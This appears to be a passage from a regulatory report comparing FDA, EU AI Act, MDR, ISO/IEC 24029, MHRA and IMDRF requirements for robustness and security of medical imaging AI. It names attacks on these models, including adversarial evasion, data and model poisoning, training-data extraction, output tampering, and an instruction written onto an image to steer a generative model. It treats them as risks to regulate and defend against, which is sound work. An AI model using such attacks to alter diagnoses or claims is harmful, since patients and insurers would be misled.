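The Federal Register (2025) states that the draft is "not final nor is it for implementation" and gives 7 April 2025 as the deadline for public comments. MedTech Dive reported that the final version was on the FDA's lower-priority B-list for fiscal 2026. The FDA publishes B-list documents as resources permit, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*.

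On 1 October 2026 the FDA put finalising the draft among its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which runs to the end of September 2027. Taylor (2026) notes in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency also plans a draft on generative AI in the same period. No final version seems to have appeared yet, so the passages on robustness and evasion remain as they were in January 2025. Being on a priority list doesn't guarantee that a document will be finished, and the FDA dropped four documents from the previous year's A-list when it issued its fiscal 2026 list.

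### The current cybersecurity guidance

The FDA's general cybersecurity guidance is final. The latest version, dated 3 February 2026, differs little from the June 2025 version it replaced. The FDA replaced references to its old manufacturing rules with references to the new ones, which rely on an international standard (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*). It used a procedure meant for minor changes and technical clarifications (DLA Piper, 2026, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance*).

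The FDA explicitly applies its security objectives to AI devices. These objectives include authenticity, which covers data integrity, so a manufacturer could reasonably propose signed images as a control. The FDA also uses the word "robustness" in its list of recommended tests, under malformed and unexpected inputs. There it seems to mean that the software keeps working when it receives bad data, which is different from giving the right diagnosis for a slightly altered scan.

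One passage supports a worst-case view of errors. In ordinary software testing, a manufacturer may leave a defect unfixed because it has little effect or rarely occurs. In security testing, the FDA argues, the same defect may need fixing if somebody could exploit it. This reasoning fits adversarial examples well, because they almost never arise by chance but an attacker can produce them at will.

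The advice on updates is less suited to AI. The FDA treats some changes as generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity". For these changes, manufacturers can submit much less security documentation, mainly covering any critical vulnerabilities, any serious ones they have fixed, and changes to their earlier plans.

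Retraining a diagnostic model would often fit that description, yet it can greatly change the model's worst-case accuracy, as Dong and colleagues' comparison of training methods showed. If a manufacturer dropped adversarial training from an update, the model's clean accuracy would probably improve, but the model could lose nearly all its protection against attack, even if nothing else in the software changed. A reviewer could ask about this, but the guidance wouldn't prompt the manufacturer to mention it.

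### Fifteen threats to machine learning devices

Manufacturers can get more specific help from CR515:2025, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical technology. The FDA has formally recognised it. According to Hogan Lovells, it describes 15 types of threat across the life of a machine learning model. They include:

- adversarial evasion
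- poisoning of the training data or of the model itself
- attacks that extract sensitive training data from a model
- tampering with the model's output
- compromised software libraries or other components from outside suppliers

The report also covers how to assess these risks by their effect on patients and what to do about them at each stage of development. Including output tampering is useful because adversarial training would not prevent it. A manufacturer that worked through the list would at least have to consider evasion, but would still have to choose an attack and a budget for its tests.

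### Generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, a category that would include models that answer questions about a scan. The agency asked for views on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. A discussion paper is an earlier step than draft guidance and makes no recommendations to manufacturers.

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes the proposal as a competency-based approach. The proposal drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), describes a framework with two axes: how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber,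 a business lobby, supports this structure but wants the FDA to refine it.

Both axes are relevant to robustness. An altered image is more dangerous when no doctor checks the answer, and a missed cancer is worse than a clumsy description of a healthy lung. But neither axis covers who supplies the images and text. A model that reads only scans sent directly from the hospital's scanner is much harder to attack than one that accepts uploads from strangers, even if the two models are equally independent and their mistakes equally serious. This difference matters more for generative models, because an attacker may only need to write an instruction on the image.

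## What do European and international rules ask for?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require manufacturers to make most diagnostic imaging models resilient to faults and, where appropriate, to protect them against adversarial examples. The requirement applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028, although a pending reform could change that. The Act sets no minimum worst-case accuracy or perturbation budget. It leaves the details to technical standards, and the European standards on robustness and cybersecurity are unfinished.

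### When an imaging model counts as high-risk

Apart from its bans, the AI Act sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a medical model is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Notified bodies, organisations approved by national authorities, carry out these assessments.

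Whether a device needs a notified body depends on its class under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU's main law on medical devices. Rule 11 of the MDR classifies software by the harm that a wrong decision could cause:

| What the software does | MDR class | Notified body | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm | III | Yes | Yes |
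| Informs decisions that could cause serious harm or lead to surgery | IIb | Yes | Yes |
| Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes | Yes |
| Most other medical software | I | Usually no | Usually no |

A model that suggests a diagnosis from an X-ray or a photograph of a mole is therefore normally in class IIa or above under the MDR, and high-risk under the AI Act. The EU's guidance on classifying software, MDCG 2019-11, puts a model that analyses images to guide the treatment of acute stroke in class III. A revised version of the guidance came out in June 2025, according to Sobande (2025). The high-risk label doesn't affect the MDR class (OpenRegulatory, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2026).

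Some classifiers with the same technical problems may not count as high-risk under the AI Act. Under certain conditions, the MDR lets hospitals build devices for their own patients without a notified body, so a classifier built this way would probably not be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the Act. An insurer's classifier that only decides whether to pay a claim may not be a medical device at all. The Act separately lists risk assessment and pricing in health insurance as high-risk, but approving a claim is arguably neither.

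### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout its life. The paragraph doesn't define "appropriate". A manufacturer that dropped adversarial training from an update would have trouble arguing that the model's robustness had stayed consistent.

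Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with groups such as metrology institutes to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The paragraph sets no deadline and doesn't oblige manufacturers to use the results.

Paragraph 3 requires manufacturers to declare the model's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Clean accuracy would satisfy this. Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions to describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer tested, along with known circumstances that could affect it. A hospital should therefore get some information about how the model performs on poor images or under attack. But the manufacturer chooses the test, so one might report accuracy at five levels of blur and another at only one mild level.

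Paragraph 4, which covers ordinary faults, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A noisy scanner or a badly lit photograph would seem to qualify. The paragraph suggests backups and fail-safe plans. For an imaging model, a fail-safe could be a quality filter that rejects unreadable images, although such filters left many patients without a result in the clinics described earlier. A second model could serve as a backup, but it might fail on the same images if it shared the first one's design and training data.

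The same paragraph requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs become the input for later training. For example, a model that missed faint tumours might label those scans healthy, learn from its own labels and become worse at finding such tumours.

Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws.

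This is more explicit about adversarial examples than the binding US law on device cybersecurity, but it leaves manufacturers a lot of choice. A manufacturer could train the model on adversarial examples, or leave it unchanged and rely on signed images and access controls. The second approach might well be enough for a model that reads only a hospital's own scans. It isn't clear that either approach would require the manufacturer to measure worst-case accuracy.

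The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also hard to apply to the attacker with the strongest motive, a clinic that sends an insurer an altered picture of a mole. The clinic has permission to submit images, so a lawyer could argue that it is authorised. An opposing lawyer could argue that nobody authorised it to submit a falsified image. The later sentence on adversarial examples describes them as inputs designed to make a model err, without specifying who sends them.

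In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) distinguish non-adversarial robustness, such as coping with distribution shift, from adversarial robustness, which roughly matches the split between paragraphs 4 and 5. They find shortcomings in the provisions and a gap between the legal terms and those machine learning researchers use. They hope their analysis will help the people writing the standards and benchmarks.

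Until those exist, a manufacturer may have little more than general checklists to work from. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions on whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. A manufacturer could answer yes to both after running a test so easy that any model would pass.

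### August 2028, unless the law changes again

Article 15 was originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which moved the date to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). The reasons given in the regulation are late standards and national authorities that were not ready. For high-risk systems in other fields, such as hiring and education, Article 15 applies earlier, from 2 December 2027.

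The main dates for medical devices are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules that may switch off overlapping duties |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for MDR notified bodies that assess AI to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to high-risk medical devices |
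| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Many models on sale in August 2028 will be exempt, because the Act will apply to a model already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. A model counts as on the market once one copy has been sold, so a manufacturer that sells the first copy of a chest X-ray model in July 2028 can keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 15.

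This could discourage improvements. Retraining the model to resist attacks might count as a significant design change, and the manufacturer would then have to meet every high-risk requirement, none of which would apply if it left the model vulnerable. The 2030 deadline for systems "intended to be used by public authorities" may limit the problem, but it is unclear whether that phrase covers a model sold to a public hospital.

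The Commission may also limit some duties, including those in Article 15, where the MDR already provides equal or better protection. It could reasonably argue for limiting the accuracy requirement, since the MDR has one too. The argument would be much weaker for the requirement on adversarial examples, which the MDR doesn't mention.

A larger change may come from a separate MDR reform that the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would relax the classification of certain devices. If an imaging model dropped to class I and no longer needed a notified body, it would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1).

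The Commission's proposal would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Article 15 does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into the law for each type of product. The Digital Omnibus has already moved machinery to Section B, and it orders the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices could therefore end up with equivalent requirements in another law, with weaker ones, or with a gap while the EU writes them.

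TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns that medical devices could leave the AI Act almost unnoticed in this way. TÜV-Verband has an interest in keeping these assessments, because some of the German testing organisations it represents are notified bodies and earn fees from them.

The reform is not yet law because the European Parliament and national health ministers still have to agree on a final text. Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, as RAPS reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The ministers agreed their own position on 8 December 2026, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). The same day, the association TÜV-Verband objected in *Medizinprodukte* that the ministers' version would lower safety requirements for AI. For now, manufacturers have to plan for August 2028.

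### What medical device law already requires

The MDR has applied since May 2021, and several of its general safety requirements bear on robustness:

- Diagnostic devices must be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of their accuracy.
- Software must give repeatable and reliable results, and manufacturers must reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible.
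- Developers must follow the state of the art in risk management, information security and testing.
- Software for mobile devices must take account of surroundings, including varying light and noise.
- Devices must be protected, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working properly.

The MDR's rule on mobile devices is clearly relevant to skin-lesion apps, because a patient may photograph a mole in a dim bathroom. The MDR doesn't specify how dim the test images should be or how much accuracy the app is allowed to lose.

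The security requirements concern access, so they would cover an intruder who breaks into a hospital archive but apply less clearly to somebody who submits an adversarial image through the ordinary upload page. A notified body could still raise the problem, because manufacturers must manage risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and follow the state of the art. A manufacturer would struggle to argue that adversarial examples are unforeseeable, because researchers have studied them for more than a decade.

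The public sees little of this evidence. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. A retinal classifier in class IIa or IIb doesn't need one.

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), published on 19 June, explains how the two laws fit together. This non-binding set of questions and answers comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, where national regulators meet, and the board that coordinates the AI Act. Its main message is that both laws apply to the same device at the same time. A manufacturer can use one quality management system, one technical file and one plan for monitoring the device after sale, but OpenRegulatory stresses that these must fully cover both sets of requirements.

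A manufacturer could therefore cover blurred images and adversarial examples in the risk analysis it already does for the MDR. The technical file must describe how the manufacturer measured robustness and include the test reports. One notified body can then check everything in a single assessment.

Under the AI Act, the notified body can ask for more tests and must run its own if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory. It can also obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only if other ways of checking compliance have failed. With the parameters, it could run a white-box attack such as AutoAttack, which hospitals usually can't do. But a notified body that was satisfied with a weak attack would have no reason to request access.

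### Standards that could define "appropriate"

Manufacturers usually show that they comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. Following one is voluntary, but if a manufacturer does, authorities must presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard that specified a set of image faults, an attack and a pass mark could make compliance with Article 15 testable.

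The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out that month. The rest were still in development, including those meant to cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

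A quality management standard sets rules for how a company organises its work, such as who approves a test and how to record the result. A company could follow the standard fully and still test its model only on clean images.

Authorities will treat other digital products as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if they satisfy the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That law excludes devices covered by the MDR, so makers of diagnostic models can't use it to show that they meet Article 15.

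The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals directly with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, is an overview and contains no requirements. It sorts assessment methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on samples, formal methods prove properties mathematically, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. It also sets out a testing sequence, in which testers state the robustness goal, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results and decide whether the model met the goal.

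Part 2, published in 2023, is a full standard on formal methods. The tester defines a domain (a range of possible inputs) and tries to prove that the model behaves acceptably everywhere in it. One property it covers is stability, which for a classifier means that the diagnosis stays the same throughout the domain. Certified accuracy counts this kind of proof when the domain is every image within a norm budget of the original.

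One common technique replaces each pixel value with an interval. Suppose a tiny model reads two pixels, a and b, and reports disease when its score is above 1:

score = 3a − 2b

If a is 0.80 and b is 0.30, the score is 1.8. With a budget of ε = 0.02, a can be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.82 and b from 0.28 to 0.32. The lowest possible score combines the smallest a with the largest b:

lowest score = 3 × 0.78 − 2 × 0.32 = 1.70

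The score is still above 1, so no perturbation within the budget can change the diagnosis. In general the lowest score is 1.8 − 5ε, and the proof works for any ε below 0.16.

In a deep network, the software repeats this calculation layer by layer, and the intervals can become much too wide. Suppose a later layer subtracts a, which lies between 0.78 and 0.82, from an exact copy of itself. The answer is always 0, but if the software treats the two copies as unrelated, it can conclude only that the result lies between −0.04 and 0.04. Over many layers, such errors can make a proof fail even for an image that no attacker could exploit. More precise methods take more computing time.

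Part 2 therefore gives manufacturers a method and a vocabulary but no pass mark. They still have to choose the domain and decide what share of images needs a proof. ISO has also been working on a third part, on statistical methods, which may suit noise and blur better because those faults vary at random. No part of the series is a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following the standards doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

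### Britain and the international forum

Great Britain has its own device regulations, which date from 2002 and don't mention adversarial examples. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published an AI strategy in April 2024 that adopts the government's five principles for AI, the first of which is "safety, security and robustness". The strategy doesn't specify a noise test or an attack for manufacturers to run.

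The MHRA, the FDA and Canada's regulator published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, issued its own version in January 2025. One principle is that testing should show how a device performs under clinically relevant conditions, which could include poor images. Two others are to follow good security practices throughout a device's life and to monitor models in use. The principles are not binding, and they are too general to specify which faults or attacks a manufacturer should test.

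### How the instruments compare

None of these instruments requires a manufacturer to publish worst-case accuracy. The table includes the FDA's draft guidance for comparison:

| Instrument | Binding? | Noise and poor images | Adversarial examples | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Resilience to faults required, no set test | Measures required where appropriate, no set test | Accuracy and tested robustness in the instructions for use |
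| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes, since May 2021 | Reliable performance required; light and noise named for mobile software | Not named; protection against unauthorised access required | Summary for implants and class III devices only |
| MDCG 2025-6 | No | Explains how the two EU laws combine | Explains how the two EU laws combine | No separate duty |
| CEN-CENELEC standards for the AI Act | Voluntary, with legal benefits once listed | In development | In development | Not settled |
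| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Voluntary | Proofs over a range the tester chooses | Proofs over a range the tester chooses | None |
| MHRA strategy, 2024 | No | Robustness as a general principle | Security as a general principle | No robustness figures |
| IMDRF principles, 2025 | No | Testing under clinically relevant conditions | General security practices | Clear information for users, no robustness figures |
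| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | No, though a separate US law requires cybersecurity | Assessment of foreseeable changes in the input | Explanation of how security testing covers risks to the model | Suggested model card without robustness figures |
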